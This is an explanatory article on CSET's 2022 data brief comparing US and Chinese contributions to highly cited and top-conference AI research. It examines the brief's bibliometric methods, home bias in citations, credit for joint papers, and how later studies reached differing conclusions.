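# CSET's Comparison of US and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research

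## What the brief asked and how it counted papers

*Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research* is a data brief, a short statistical study, by Ashwin Acharya and Brian Dunn. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published it in January 2022. Acharya and Dunn counted the influential papers on artificial intelligence (AI) that researchers in the United States and China produced between 2010 and 2019. They measured influence by how often later papers cited a paper and by whether it had appeared at a leading AI conference. China caught up with the United States in highly cited papers in 2019 but was still well behind in papers at leading conferences.

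CSET opened in early 2019 to give policymakers analysis of new technologies and how they affect security. Its main funder was Open Philanthropy, and CSET put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million. White House reports have cited its work, and former staff have gone on to the National Security Council and Congress. CSET's page on Ashwin Acharya lists him as a research analyst in research policy and bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications. He had earlier co-written an analysis of Chinese government spending on AI research.

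### The dispute over quality

Hardly anyone doubted that China published a lot of AI research. The Allen Institute for AI's *China May Overtake US in AI Research* reported that China passed the United States in number of AI papers as early as 2006. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, a compilation of AI statistics from Stanford University, China had published the largest share of the world's AI journal papers since 2017. In 2020 its share was 18.0 percent, compared with 12.3 percent for the United States.

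Some observers doubted how much China's AI papers contributed to fundamental advances. McKinsey's *Artificial intelligence implications for China*, a discussion paper for a 2017 forum, placed China behind the United States and Britain in fundamental research that advances the field. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* rated Chinese work on algorithms as high in quality but still short of fundamental innovation. Chinese scholars made the same complaint. Daitian Li and colleagues wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* in February 2021 that China's totals of papers and patents were rising fast while "truly original ideas and breakthrough technologies are lacking".

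By then, China led the United States on some measures. According to the AI Index, China received 20.7 percent of citations to AI journal papers in 2020, and the United States received 19.8 percent. But much of the work that AI researchers care about appears at conferences or as preprints, which authors post online before or without peer review. In the summary that CSET published with the brief, Acharya and Dunn also connected the question to the larger one of whether Beijing can foster innovation that matters, which American and European observers had sometimes doubted.

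### What a citation can stand for

When a researcher cites a paper, she records that she used it, built on it or at least had to deal with it. Citation counts are therefore a natural proxy for influence, and few alternatives would work for comparing hundreds of thousands of papers, since no panel of experts could read them all.

The critics had said that Chinese work lacked originality as well as influence. A high Chinese citation count is good evidence against the claim that other researchers ignore Chinese papers. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that the papers contain few new ideas, because a paper can collect many citations for a useful dataset, a survey or a small improvement to a popular method. Citation counts also leave out work that companies and militaries choose not to publish.

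Home bias also makes citation counts a weaker way to compare two very large countries. Researchers tend to cite work from their own country more than its share of the literature would predict. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) found that both countries get more citations from their own researchers than from those of any other country. Chinese AI papers drew at least half of their citations from within China, while American papers drew somewhat less than half from within the United States. Size alone can't explain those figures, given the journal shares of 18 and 12 percent in the AI Index, though the comparison is rough because the data differ. So if a country's research community doubles in size, its citation counts will rise even if nobody abroad changes what they read.

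### Merging six databases

Acharya and Dunn began with CSET's merged corpus, which combines scholarly papers from six databases, with duplicates removed. Web of Science and Dimensions are commercial citation indexes. Microsoft Academic Graph was a free index that Microsoft ran until 2021. arXiv is the preprint server where most AI researchers post their papers, and Papers with Code matched papers to software. China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI) holds Chinese-language work.

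The choices to include CNKI and arXiv matter most for the comparison. CSET added CNKI because its other sources are predominantly in English, and it warns that its counts may therefore differ from counts that leave CNKI out. It included arXiv because private laboratories often publish nowhere else. Acharya and Dunn give the example of "Deep Double Descent", an OpenAI preprint that ranked in the highest percentile of computer science papers for 2019.

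The merging can go wrong. *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure for an earlier version with four of the six databases. A program compares six features of each pair of records: title, abstract, year, authors' surnames, digital identifier (DOI) and reference list, which it uses only within a single database. If three features agree, it treats the two records as one paper. A second pass looks for near-identical titles and abstracts among papers from the same year. If a preprint appears in December and its authors rewrite the abstract before a conference publishes it the next summer, only the title and surnames still agree. Because the years also differ, the second pass won't compare the two records, and the paper may well remain as both, with its citations split between them.

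Chinese-language papers also drop out at a higher rate than English ones. The method can use only papers with at least one recorded citation or reference, and reference lists are harder to read by machine in some databases than in others. In Rahkovsky and colleagues' figures for all fields of science, about 58 percent of the unique English-language documents reached the final set, compared with about 34 percent of the Chinese-language ones. Their software matched only about half of the non-Chinese references in CNKI papers, but roughly three quarters of references in Web of Science. Few of the lost papers would have ranked among the world's most cited, but their references would have added to other papers' citation counts. Without knowing which papers they cited, it is hard to say whether the loss hurts Chinese or American papers more.

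Anyone repeating the count today will start from different data sources. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), CSET's public data platform, lists its current sources in its *Documentation* as The Lens, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and arXiv, none of which is a specifically Chinese-language database.

### Finding AI papers through clusters

To pick out the AI papers, Acharya and Dunn used research clusters, which are groups of papers that cite one another more than they cite papers outside the group. Searching for words like "neural network" can miss papers because vocabulary changes quickly and plenty of technical abstracts never use the general terms.

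Rahkovsky and colleagues built the clusters from citations, without deciding what any cluster was about. They started with a network of about 55 million papers from all of science, linked by 1.4 billion citations. An algorithm divided the network into groups so that far more citations fell within groups than would by chance. The researchers then dissolved every group of fewer than 50 papers and moved each of its papers to the cluster with which it shared the most citations, which left 126,915 clusters.

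A classifier then predicts from each paper's title and abstract whether it concerns AI. CSET researchers trained it on arXiv, where authors tag their own papers by subject, using papers tagged as artificial intelligence, machine learning or multi-agent systems as positive examples. The classifier reads only English, so a list of Chinese search terms is used to identify AI papers in Chinese. Computer vision, language processing and robotics each had a separate classifier, and a vision paper without one of the three general tags counted as a negative example for the main classifier. Vision papers seem to have been included anyway, which matters for a comparison with China because its researchers publish heavily on vision. Rahkovsky and colleagues found that vision made up nearly half of the fastest-growing AI clusters on their map.

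Acharya and Dunn ended up with 1,897 clusters. The main condition was that the classifier or the Chinese search terms marked at least half of a cluster's papers as AI. CSET's *Creating a Map of Science and Measuring the Role of AI* recommends two further filters for studies of AI clusters. At least half of the papers must have received a label at all, whether "AI" or "not AI", and the cluster must be no more than 20 years old. The classifier labels only papers from 2010 onwards, so an old cluster can be full of papers that it never judged. (Rahkovsky and colleagues report just 600 AI clusters, but they used an older map and counted only clusters with at least 20 recent papers. The gap between the two totals is no measure of growth.)

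The brief counts every paper in a qualifying cluster as an AI publication, whether or not the paper itself is about AI. This is the method's oddest feature, but it is reasonable because applied papers, such as those on piloting drones, often have many citation links to AI research while their abstracts discuss something else. The clusters include these papers, as well as papers in languages that neither the classifier nor the Chinese search terms can handle.

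Counting papers by cluster causes errors in both directions. A paper on drone hardware may be counted because it shares a cluster with the AI papers it cites, and an AI paper is left out if most of the papers in its cluster are about another subject. CSET's *Locating AI Research in the Map of Science* gives examples on either side of the 50 percent cutoff. A medical cluster on detecting skin cancer with neural networks had between 50 and 75 percent AI papers, enough to be counted. An engineering cluster on adaptive teaching software, with 2,712 papers, had between 25 and 50 percent, so all its AI papers would be left out. Nearly all clusters above 50 percent belong to computer science, so the brief covers little of the use of AI in other sciences.

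Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023), in *Identifying AI Research*, later measured how large these errors are. They compared four ways of finding AI papers, treating arXiv's subject tags as correct, then checked how many papers from top AI conferences each one found.

| Method | Share of its arXiv finds that carry an AI tag | Share of AI-tagged arXiv papers it finds | Share of top-conference papers it finds |
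|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Microsoft-style field labels | 80% | 64% | 44% |
| Research clusters | 89% | 72% | 76% |
| Newer arXiv classifier, paper by paper | 89% | 87% | 81% |

Clusters were clearly a better choice than keywords, but they still missed about a quarter of the conference papers, which any study of leading AI research should include. The newer classifier did better, though it was trained on the kind of paper used in the test. CSET has since adopted a classifier for its own counts. The errors also differ between countries. Among all AI papers since 2010, not just highly cited ones, Schoeberl and colleagues found a Chinese affiliation on 35 percent of those identified by clusters and 44 percent of those identified by keywords. The American share was 13 to 14 percent with every method. The brief's cluster method gives China the lowest share of total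 output of the four methods.

### Ranking by citations, and what "top 5 percent" means

Raw citation counts favour old papers over new ones, and medicine over mathematics. Acharya and Dunn therefore ranked each paper only against papers from the same broad field and year. A paper counts as highly cited if it is at or above the 95th percentile of that group.

The brief stops at 2019 to give papers time to collect citations. It was published in January 2022, so the newest papers had had only about two years. Ranking papers within each year corrects for most of this, because all the 2019 papers had the same short time. It would not correct for a difference in how quickly the two countries' papers collect citations, and 2019, the year in which China reached parity, is also the year whose papers had the least time to collect them.

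The brief's summary calls the papers that pass this test "top-5-percent AI publications". Read literally, that is wrong, because the test compares papers across a broad field such as computer science. AI papers are unusually well cited within that field, so many more than 5 percent of them pass. Suppose computer scientists publish 100,000 papers in a year, 20,000 of them on AI, and the 5,000 most cited pass. If 2,600 of those 5,000 are on AI, then 13 percent of AI papers pass, compared with 3 percent of the rest.

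The papers counted as high-impact make up 13 percent of AI publications from 2015 to 2019, or 79,000 out of roughly 600,000. The top 5 percent of AI papers, taken literally, would have been a much more selective group of about 30,000. The parity finding therefore applies to roughly the most cited eighth of AI research and doesn't show who wrote the few hundred most widely read papers.

### Assigning papers to countries

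The brief assigns papers to countries by the institutions their authors list, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford adds to the American count. This method suits questions about where research takes place, but not questions about which country's citizens have the skills to do it.

Many papers have authors in more than one country. CSET uses full counting, which gives one whole credit to each country with at least one affiliated author. Fractional counting instead divides a single credit among the authors' institutions or countries. For a paper with four authors at American universities and one at a Chinese university, full counting gives each country 1, whereas a fractional count by author gives the United States 0.8 and China 0.2. CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* explains that it uses full counting because nobody can observe how much each co-author contributed. However,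 full counting includes each US-Chinese collaboration in both national totals, so adding the totals counts those papers twice. It also makes a country that often plays a small part in other people's papers look stronger than a fractional count would.

Some papers have no usable affiliation. Acharya and Dunn could link 77 percent of recent AI publications to a country, and 92 percent of the highly cited ones. The second figure is fairly reassuring because their main result depends on highly cited papers, but the missing 8 percent could still change the outcome of a close comparison if most of those papers came from one country. Rahkovsky and colleagues assumed a Chinese affiliation for Chinese-language papers in CNKI, which supplied a country for only about 2 percent more articles in their data.

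### The thirteen conferences

For their second measure, Acharya and Dunn counted top-venue papers, those published at one of the 13 AI conferences listed by CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science departments by their publications. In AI, publishing at one of these conferences carries much of the prestige that publishing in a good journal does in other fields. The count doesn't use clusters, and home bias in citations cannot affect it because expert reviewers select the papers before anyone has had time to cite them.

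Schoeberl and colleagues list two conferences on AI in general (AAAI and IJCAI), three on computer vision (CVPR, ECCV and ICCV) and three on language (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP). The others are ICML and NeurIPS for machine learning, KDD for data mining, SIGIR for information retrieval, and the World Wide Web conference. Not every paper at these conferences is about AI. For example, the team's classifier rejected a 2013 World Wide Web conference paper on Silk Road, the anonymous online market. The conferences also work almost entirely in English, so the count excludes any Chinese group that publishes only in Chinese, however good its work.

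The strangest omission from the list is the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main venues for deep learning, the family of methods behind most recent progress in AI. The list does include three computer vision conferences. Since the brief finds American work concentrated in new deep learning algorithms and Chinese work in computer vision, this selection probably makes the American lead look a little smaller than it was.

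## What the counts showed and how the authors checked them

In 2013, researchers in the United States published about 3,600 highly cited AI papers and researchers in China about 2,300. By 2019, American output had more than doubled to 8,000 and Chinese output had more than tripled to 7,900. These were 39 and 38 percent of the 20,800 such papers worldwide.

A difference of 100 papers is too small to show which country was ahead in 2019, because about 8 percent of highly cited papers had no known country, which would come to more than 1,600 papers at the 2019 volume. According to CSET, US-Chinese collaborations made up 24 percent of each country's highly cited papers in 2019, or about 1,900 papers. Without them, the two countries would still be about even, with roughly 6,000 each.

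Home bias is a more serious worry. To test their result, Acharya and Dunn looked at where the citations came from, a measure that doesn't use citations, and a smaller group of even more widely cited papers.

### Citations from abroad

Highly cited Chinese papers consistently received about 35 percent of their citations from outside China, a share that should have fallen if China's rise came only from Chinese authors citing one another more. The number of foreign citations also rose steadily.

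This test is a little harder to pass than it looks, because home citations should take up more of the total as a country's share of the world's papers grows. Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022) found that Chinese AI output grew about 14 percent a year from 2015 to 2019, slightly faster than the world's, in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, a companion brief limited to papers in English. So foreign interest in highly cited Chinese papers had to grow for the 35 percent to hold.

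American papers received about 58 percent of their citations from abroad. Acharya and Dunn attribute the gap with Chinese papers to the closer ties between the United States and other leading producers of AI research. Their figures on co-authorship fit that explanation. Chinese papers with foreign co-authors drew 43 percent of their citations from abroad, and those without drew 30 percent. But part of this difference would arise almost automatically, because foreign co-authors cite their own papers and tell their colleagues about them. Stronger researchers may also find foreign partners more easily.

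The steady foreign share is good evidence that China's rise did not come from growing insularity, but much weaker evidence that the two countries were level in 2019. If a paper needs 50 citations to count as highly cited, a Chinese paper with 33 citations from home and 17 from abroad qualifies, while an American paper with 20 from home and 27 from abroad does not, even though it has more foreign citations. If that happens often, the Chinese total is too high every year, even if the foreign share stays at 35 percent.

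### How large China's home bias is

The best-known version of this objection concerns science as a whole. In *Paper tiger?*, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025) studied 3.75 million articles published in 461 leading journals between 2000 and 2021. Chinese articles received 57.2 percent of their citations from China, while American articles received 37.1 percent of theirs from the United States.

To allow for the size of each country, Qiu and colleagues subtract the share of citations that a country would get from itself if authors everywhere cited without regard to nationality. That expected share is simply the country's share of the world's publications:

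home bias = share of citations from home − share of world publications

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of citations from home | 57.2% | 37.1% |
| Share of world publications (implied) | 14.9% | 21.2% |
| Home bias, in percentage points | 42.3 | 15.9 |

China's home bias was the largest of any major country, up from 28.5 points at the start of the period. It was also the largest in 18 of 20 fields, including computer science. When Qiu and colleagues discounted each country's excess home citations, China fell from second to fourth in total citations, behind the United States, Britain and Germany.

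The 42.3-point figure shouldn't be applied to AI, where China publishes a much larger share of the papers. The brief's figures imply home shares of 65 percent for highly cited Chinese papers and 42 percent for American ones. Schoeberl and colleagues used research clusters to estimate publication shares of about 35 percent for China and 13 percent for the United States. With those shares, the formula gives a home bias of about 30 points for both countries. With the AI Index's shares of journal papers in 2020, 18 percent for China and 12 percent for the United States, it gives 47 points for China and 30 for the United States. Neither pair of shares matches the brief's papers and years exactly, so these estimates are rough. Depending on how AI papers are counted, China's home bias in AI could be anywhere from about the same as America's to one and a half times as large.

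Researchers also disagree about the trend. In *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, Deng, Ma and Liu (2026) randomly shuffled the citation links in a network of about 45 million publications from all fields. They preserved each paper's number of references and citations, and the publication years of the citing and cited papers for each link. They then divided the actual home share by the share in the shuffled network. China's ratio stayed above 1, so Chinese papers got more home citations than chance would produce, but it had been falling and was relatively low among the five countries studied. They conclude that much of China's apparent home bias comes from the size of its output.

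Matching the years is a real improvement. Most Chinese papers are recent, so most of their potential citers wrote at a time when China was already publishing a great deal. An average publication share for 2000 to 2021 sets the expected home share too low. (Qiu and colleagues also ran their comparison within four shorter periods, though, and China still stood out.)

The falling ratio is less impressive, because some of the fall results from how the ratio is calculated. Suppose a country's expected home share rises from 10 to 20 percent and its actual share from 50 to 60. The ratio drops from 5 to 3, while the difference that Qiu and colleagues use stays at 40 points. With an expected share of 20 percent, a ratio of 5 would require an actual share of 100 percent. Deng and colleagues work at Chinese institutions, and their funding included a project for China's next five-year plan, but the arithmetic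 is a better reason for caution than the funding.

A third method suggests that China's preference for citing its own papers rose. Gates, Mane and Gao (2024) removed all citations between papers with a shared author or institution in *The increasing fragmentation of global science limits the diffusion of ideas*. They then estimated the probability that a random Chinese paper has more citations from China than a random paper from elsewhere, where 0.5 would mean no preference. The Chinese value jumped after 2010 and passed 0.63 in 2017. Countries that favoured their own work ranged from 0.53 for Belgium to over 0.8 for Ethiopia, so China's value wasn't extreme.

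### Why foreigners cite Chinese papers less

A low foreign share can also come from foreign researchers overlooking good work. In Gates and colleagues' data, 86 countries under-cited Chinese papers in 2017, more than under-cited any other country's papers. In *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026), Wu, Huang and colleagues found that other countries' reluctance to cite Chinese work weakened between 2000 and 2022 but did not disappear. Chinese authors readily cited American research, while American authors showed almost no tendency to cite Chinese research.

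Lower quality could explain some of this, and Gates and colleagues found that countries with fewer papers in top journals tend to be under-cited. In *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, a 2022 study of chemistry, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay tried to separate quality from nationality. They found that Chinese articles received half as many American citations as articles from other countries, and still received 28 percent fewer after controlling for quality. Only Chinese researchers with unusually deep networks in the United States overcame part of this penalty, which may also help to explain why Chinese AI papers with foreign co-authors do better abroad.

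*One Venue, Two Conferences* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2022) provides some direct evidence that American and Chinese AI researchers under-cite each other's work. It traced the references in papers from the NeurIPS conference between 2012 and 2021. Chinese institutions produced 34 percent of the papers in the dataset but received 9 percent of the citations in American papers. American authors cited European papers more often than Chinese ones, even though the dataset had six times as many Chinese papers. American papers made up 60 percent of the dataset but received 34 percent of the citations in Chinese papers.

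These figures probably exaggerate the divide. Many of the cited papers came from years when China published less. Zhao and colleagues also kept only 1,792 of 9,460 conference papers, after removing papers from multinational companies, papers with authors in more than one region, and many papers whose authors they couldn't trace. They also point out that researchers in the two countries work on somewhat different topics, which would reduce citations between them even without any prejudice.

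So foreign citations are also a biased measure, and a ranking based only on them would probably be unfair to China. In the brief's counts, China's total rose from 64 percent of the US total in 2013 to 99 percent in 2019. If correcting for home bias cut China's total by a fifth relative to the US total, China would have been at 79 percent in 2019 and, on the same trend, would have reached parity in about 2022. Home bias could easily shift the date of parity by a few years, but it is unlikely to have produced the whole rise.

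### Papers at leading conferences

China's share of papers at the 13 leading AI conferences grew from 13 percent in 2010 to 31 percent in 2019, while the American share slipped from 55 to 51 percent. This count does not use citations, so the growth suggests that citations from within China did not create the country's rise.

The conference count confirms that China was catching up but not that it had caught up, since in 2019 China had about 61 percent as many top-venue papers as the United States. China's count of highly cited papers was already 64 percent of the US number in 2013, so the conference measure puts China about six years further behind.

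Both measures reflect real impact, since 47 percent of top-venue papers were highly cited, compared with 13 percent of AI publications overall. But more than half of the top-venue papers were not highly cited, so the measures cover quite different groups of papers and need not give the same answer. Home bias may have raised China's citation counts. Chinese groups may also have sent more of their good work to journals, or found it harder to write for English-language conferences. The brief's figures can't separate these explanations, and a reader who wants a single number for 2019 has to decide which kind of recognition matters more.

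The conference gap has since changed a great deal, at least at ICLR, a major conference missing from the brief's list. In 2026 Xin reported in the *South China Morning Post* that mainland China accounted for about 44 percent of the output of the top 50 institutions at ICLR.

### A stricter cut and the role of joint papers

Acharya and Dunn found similar trends when they repeated the count at the 99th percentile. They did this because the 95th percentile is a generous cutoff for AI papers, so China could have reached parity with papers that barely qualified while the United States kept its lead among the most influential ones.

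The results for the top 1 percent of papers make it unlikely that Chinese gains were confined to papers near the cutoff. They don't correct for home bias, which affects citation counts at any percentile. They also don't isolate the handful of papers that change a field, because the top 1 percent of a subject as large as computer science still includes thousands of papers a year.

US-Chinese collaborations accounted for 10 percent of all Chinese AI papers, but 24 percent of those at or above the 95th percentile for citations and 30 percent of those at or above the 99th. Chinese partners also helped write 24 percent of highly cited American papers in 2019.

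Across all fields, CSET found that 33 percent of China's internationally co-authored papers were at or above the 90th percentile, compared with 10 percent of its other papers. This gap does not prove that collaboration makes research better. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, a 2024 study in *Scientific Reports*, makes that claim in its title. Successful researchers are more likely to find partners abroad. A US-Chinese paper also has two home audiences to cite it, so its citations would rise even if it were no better than the papers that each side writes alone.

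In a later count at the 90th percentile, CSET found that much of China's gain on the United States in highly cited AI papers came from work without international co-authors.

The two countries also seem to collaborate little for their size. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, analysed about 2 million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and compared the links between countries with those in randomised networks. American and Chinese researchers wrote more papers together and cited each other more often over time, but both counts fell further and further below what the countries' overall activity would predict. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) linked a decline in the international share of machine learning papers between 2020 and 2024 to a drop in US-Chinese collaboration.

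### Different strengths by topic

National totals hide large differences between topics. Acharya and Dunn looked for research clusters that held a disproportionate share of one country's highly cited and top-venue papers. Four of the clusters where the United States was strong had these numbers of highly cited papers from 2015 to 2019:

| Topic of cluster | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Language processing with transformers | 402 | 103 |
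| Deep reinforcement learning | 363 | 36 |
| Social effects and fairness of AI | 326 | 11 |
| Robustness to adversarial attacks | 292 | 94 |

Transformers are the type of neural network that developers later used to build large language models such as ChatGPT. Deep reinforcement learning trains neural networks by trial and error, and adversarial attacks are small changes to an input that make a model fail. Several of these topics concern new general methods, so the table gives some support to the critics who thought China was weaker in fundamental work. It doesn't prove them right, because the selection favours lopsided clusters. China's 103 highly cited papers on transformers also show that its researchers contributed to the field.

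China's leading clusters covered general computer vision, surveillance and industrial uses such as fault diagnosis (detecting failures in machinery). One surveillance topic was person re-identification, or recognising the same person in images from different cameras. Acharya and colleagues found that Chinese researchers produced 56 percent of the world's English-language papers on it from 2015 to 2019, when annual output grew from 150 papers to almost 600.

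Acharya and colleagues classed only 6 percent of Chinese computer vision papers as work on the visual surveillance of people, compared with 4 percent in the United States and 7 to 8 percent in India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. China's large output of surveillance research had more to do with its size and its concentration on vision, which made up 39 percent of its AI research in 2019, compared with 30 percent worldwide. General tasks such as object detection, which are useful for cars and medical scans as well as street cameras, were far more common.

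Concentration by topic also affects measures of home bias. When researchers in one country write more than half of the papers on a subject, they will mostly cite their compatriots, because most of the relevant work is there. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate this from national preference, and neither can the simple subtraction that Qiu and colleagues use. Qiu and colleagues also tested regressions that allow for specialisation across 20 broad fields, but a field as broad as computer science is far too coarse to capture a specialisation in person re-identification.

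The topics cover only part of each country's research, since the 16 clusters that the brief describes contain just 15 percent of highly cited AI papers. The four American-led clusters in the table contain 1,383 highly cited American papers over five years, while the United States produced about 8,000 in 2019 alone.

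## How the answer changes with the method and with newer data

Depending on the study, China overtook the United States in highly cited AI papers in 2016 or 2018, drew level in 2019, or was still behind in 2024. Much of this disagreement comes from how the studies count, and several of the counting choices shift the result in a predictable direction.

### Credit for joint papers

The brief credits every US-Chinese collaboration in full to both countries. Using CSET's share of 24 percent, about 1,896 of China's 7,900 highly cited papers in 2019 were joint papers. Here is what three different rules do to the totals, with shares of the 20,800 highly cited papers worldwide:

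| Treatment of joint papers | United States | China | US share | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit to both countries | 8,000 | 7,900 | 38.5% | 38.0% |
| Half credit to each | 7,052 | 6,952 | 33.9% | 33.4% |
| Left out | 6,104 | 6,004 | 29.3% | 28.9% |

Acharya and Dunn published only the full count. The other figures simply apply each rule to their rounded totals.

The two countries stay nearly tied under every rule because a joint paper always adds the same amount to both, which keeps the gap at 100 papers. For the same reason, the choice among these rules can't change the year in which they draw level.

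Dividing credit for joint papers by author could change the totals slightly. If 60 percent of the authors on those papers worked in China, China would have about 7,140 papers and the United States about 6,860. The table also leaves out third countries. Under fractional counting, Britain would get part of the credit for a paper from Stanford and Oxford. American researchers have closer ties than Chinese researchers to the other leading producers of AI research, so fractional counting would probably lower the US total more than China's.

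Excluding joint US-Chinese papers changes the comparison more when the two countries' totals are far apart. CSET found that in 2021 joint papers made up 28 percent of highly cited American AI papers and about 17 percent of Chinese ones. Both percentages describe the same set of papers, so China's total must have been about 1.6 times the American one (0.28 divided by 0.17), or about 165 Chinese papers for every 100 American ones. Removing the 28 joint papers from each total leaves 137 Chinese papers and 72 American ones, which raises the ratio to about 1.9.

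Removing joint papers to see how China does without American help puts China further ahead. CSET's *Research Impact, Research Output, and the Role of International Collaboration* reports a similar result for total output across all fields, where removing joint work with China reduces its partners' output by a larger proportion than China's. But it also reports that China's highly cited output drops significantly without its international collaborations. These calculations don't show what Chinese researchers would have produced alone, because people who lose a foreign co-author usually write a different paper instead of none.

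### The cut-off and the definition of AI

CSET later repeated the brief's comparison with a 90th-percentile cut-off and a model that classified each paper separately, instead of using research clusters. By this count, the United States led from 2010 to 2015 and China moved ahead in 2016. The brief had found that the two countries reached parity in 2019.

CSET changed the cut-off and the definition of AI at the same time, and both changes probably raised China's share. In an earlier CSET brief, *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking*, Murdick, Dunham and Melot (2020) tried several cut-offs and found that lower ones generally gave China a larger share. Of the four methods that Schoeberl and colleagues compared, research clusters gave China the lowest share of AI papers. Papers from the late 2010s had also had longer to collect citations by the time of the update. CSET did not report the effect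 of each of these factors separately, so nobody can say how much of the three years each accounts for.

CSET's update had China ahead for 2018 to 2022, but a count from CSET's own data platform, ETO, has the US ahead at what looks like the same cut-off. ETO's *The state of global AI research* found that 36 percent of the top 10 percent of AI articles from 2017 to 2022 had American authors and 31 percent had Chinese authors. ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese, but few of those would rank among the world's most cited.

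The comparison group may matter more. ETO takes the most cited 10 percent of AI articles in each year. CSET ranks papers within a subject field, where AI papers rank so highly that 13 percent of them passed the brief's "top 5 percent" test. ETO's "top 10 percent" is therefore more selective than the brief's "top 5 percent", and much more selective than the 90th-percentile cut-off in CSET's update. Ordered by selectivity, the three results fit the pattern that Murdick and colleagues described. China led from 2016 with the loosest cut-off and drew level in 2019 with a tighter one, while the United States stayed ahead with the tightest.

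Murdick and colleagues counted only the top 1 percent of AI papers, which should have favoured the United States, and still found that China passed it in 2018. Their treatment of joint papers may partly explain this. They dropped every paper with authors in more than one of the United States, China and the European Union, and judged the effect to be small because only 4 percent of AI articles had authors in several countries. But joint work is far more common among the most cited papers. In the brief, collaborations with the United States alone made up 30 percent of Chinese papers at the 99th percentile. Dropping papers with European co-authors probably removed more American papers than Chinese ones, which would make China appear to pass the United States earlier.

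Murdick and colleagues also measured how much definitions of AI differ by comparing a list of more than 100 search terms, a method from the publisher Elsevier that uses machine learning to weight keywords, and CSET's own classifier. Of the articles that at least one method identified as AI, all three identified 19 percent. The overlap was 32 percent for the top 1 percent by citations, so the methods differ less on influential papers but still differ greatly.

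### Databases and subfields

Two studies with the same definition can still disagree if they use different databases, because a paper's citation count varies between databases. Murdick and colleagues found that 75 percent of the AI articles in both Web of Science and Microsoft Academic Graph had fewer citations in Web of Science. The years in which China, the European Union and the United States overtook one another differed by one to three years depending on the database. A claim that China took the lead in a particular year is therefore uncertain by at least that much.

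The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank whose Critical Technology Tracker ranks countries by their research, has produced some of the most widely reported figures on China's lead. CSET compared its own results with ASPI's for papers from 2018 to 2022. Both took the top 10 percent by citations, but their methods differed in four ways:

| | CSET | ASPI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of papers | Merged corpus of six databases | Web of Science |
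| How it found papers on a subject | Field-of-study classification | Keywords in titles and abstracts |
| Joint papers | Full credit to each country | Credit divided among authors |
| Group used for citation ranking | Subject field | Papers found by the keyword searches |
| **Leader in machine learning** | United States | China |
| **Leader in language processing** | United States | About level |

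All four differences apply at once, so the comparison can't show which one reversed the result on machine learning. At least two of them probably favour China in ASPI's figures. Dividing credit reduces the US total more than China's, for the reason given above, and Schoeberl and colleagues found a higher Chinese share among AI papers when they searched by keyword.

ASPI (2024) defends its way of dividing credit by arguing that it better predicts which scientists will win Nobel Prizes or fellowships of prestigious societies. That is a good argument for using it to rank scientists but a weaker one for using it to rank countries, since the United States can benefit from a paper even if most of its authors work elsewhere.

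CSET found China ahead in AI as a whole but the United States ahead in both of these subfields. The difference is probably due to computer vision, the largest part of China's AI research. In a brief on computer vision patents, CSET reported that the United States led in the top 1 percent of AI papers when vision papers were excluded. Murdick and colleagues found that China passed the United States in vision in 2017 and in robotics in 2019, but had not passed it in language processing by 2019, when their data ended.

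Leaving out computer vision helps show where each country is strong, but it is a poor reason to conclude that the US leads AI research as a whole. Vision is a central part of the field, and removing any country's best subject will lower its rank.

In ASPI's update for 2021 to 2025, China took first place in language processing from the United States, which had led narrowly before. China also published more than three times as much high-impact research on machine learning as its nearest competitor. ASPI calls this a high risk of "technology monopoly", a rating it gives when a country has a threefold lead and at least eight of the ten leading institutions. The rating measures the concentration of papers, which anyone can still read and use.

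Some of China's large leads in the tracker come mainly from publishing more papers. Computer Weekly's *China dominates AI and advanced analytics research* gave ASPI's figures for advanced data analytics from 2019 to 2023. China published 8,672 papers and the United States 3,454, a ratio of 2.5. China had 33.2 percent of highly cited papers and the United States 14.4 percent, a ratio of 2.3. An average Chinese paper was therefore slightly less likely than an American one to be highly cited.

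### The forecasts made in 2019

The Allen Institute for AI found that in 2018 the United States contributed to 29 percent of the most cited 10 percent of AI papers and China to 26.5 percent. In 2019, the institute drew straight lines through the previous five years of data and extended them. It projected that China would overtake the United States in the most cited half of papers in 2019, in the top 10 percent in 2020 and in the top 1 percent by 2025.

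For the top 10 percent, the Allen Institute's projected date falls in the middle of the later results. CSET's update showed China ahead from 2016, before the Allen Institute made its forecast, while ETO showed the United States ahead for 2017 to 2022 as a whole. Poleg's online chart, *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research*, gives both countries full credit for joint papers and allows three years for citations to accumulate. It shows China ahead in 2022, the latest year it covers.

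For the top 1 percent, the forecast looks too slow. Murdick and colleagues had China ahead as early as 2018. They suggested three reasons for the seven-year difference:

- The two definitions of AI overlapped by only 29 percent.
- The two methods assigned 10 percent of articles to different countries.
- A great many articles have exactly the same number of citations. Murdick and colleagues included every article that tied at the cut-off, and the Allen Institute did not say how it handled ties.

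The Allen Institute's method of assigning countries was crude. It treated an institution as American if its web address ended in .com or .edu, so papers from the Chinese company Alibaba could count as American, and the institute's own papers would not, because its address ends in .org. The institute's researchers noted that at most about 5 percent of papers in either country had a .com affiliation, so misclassified companies probably weren't the main cause of the difference.

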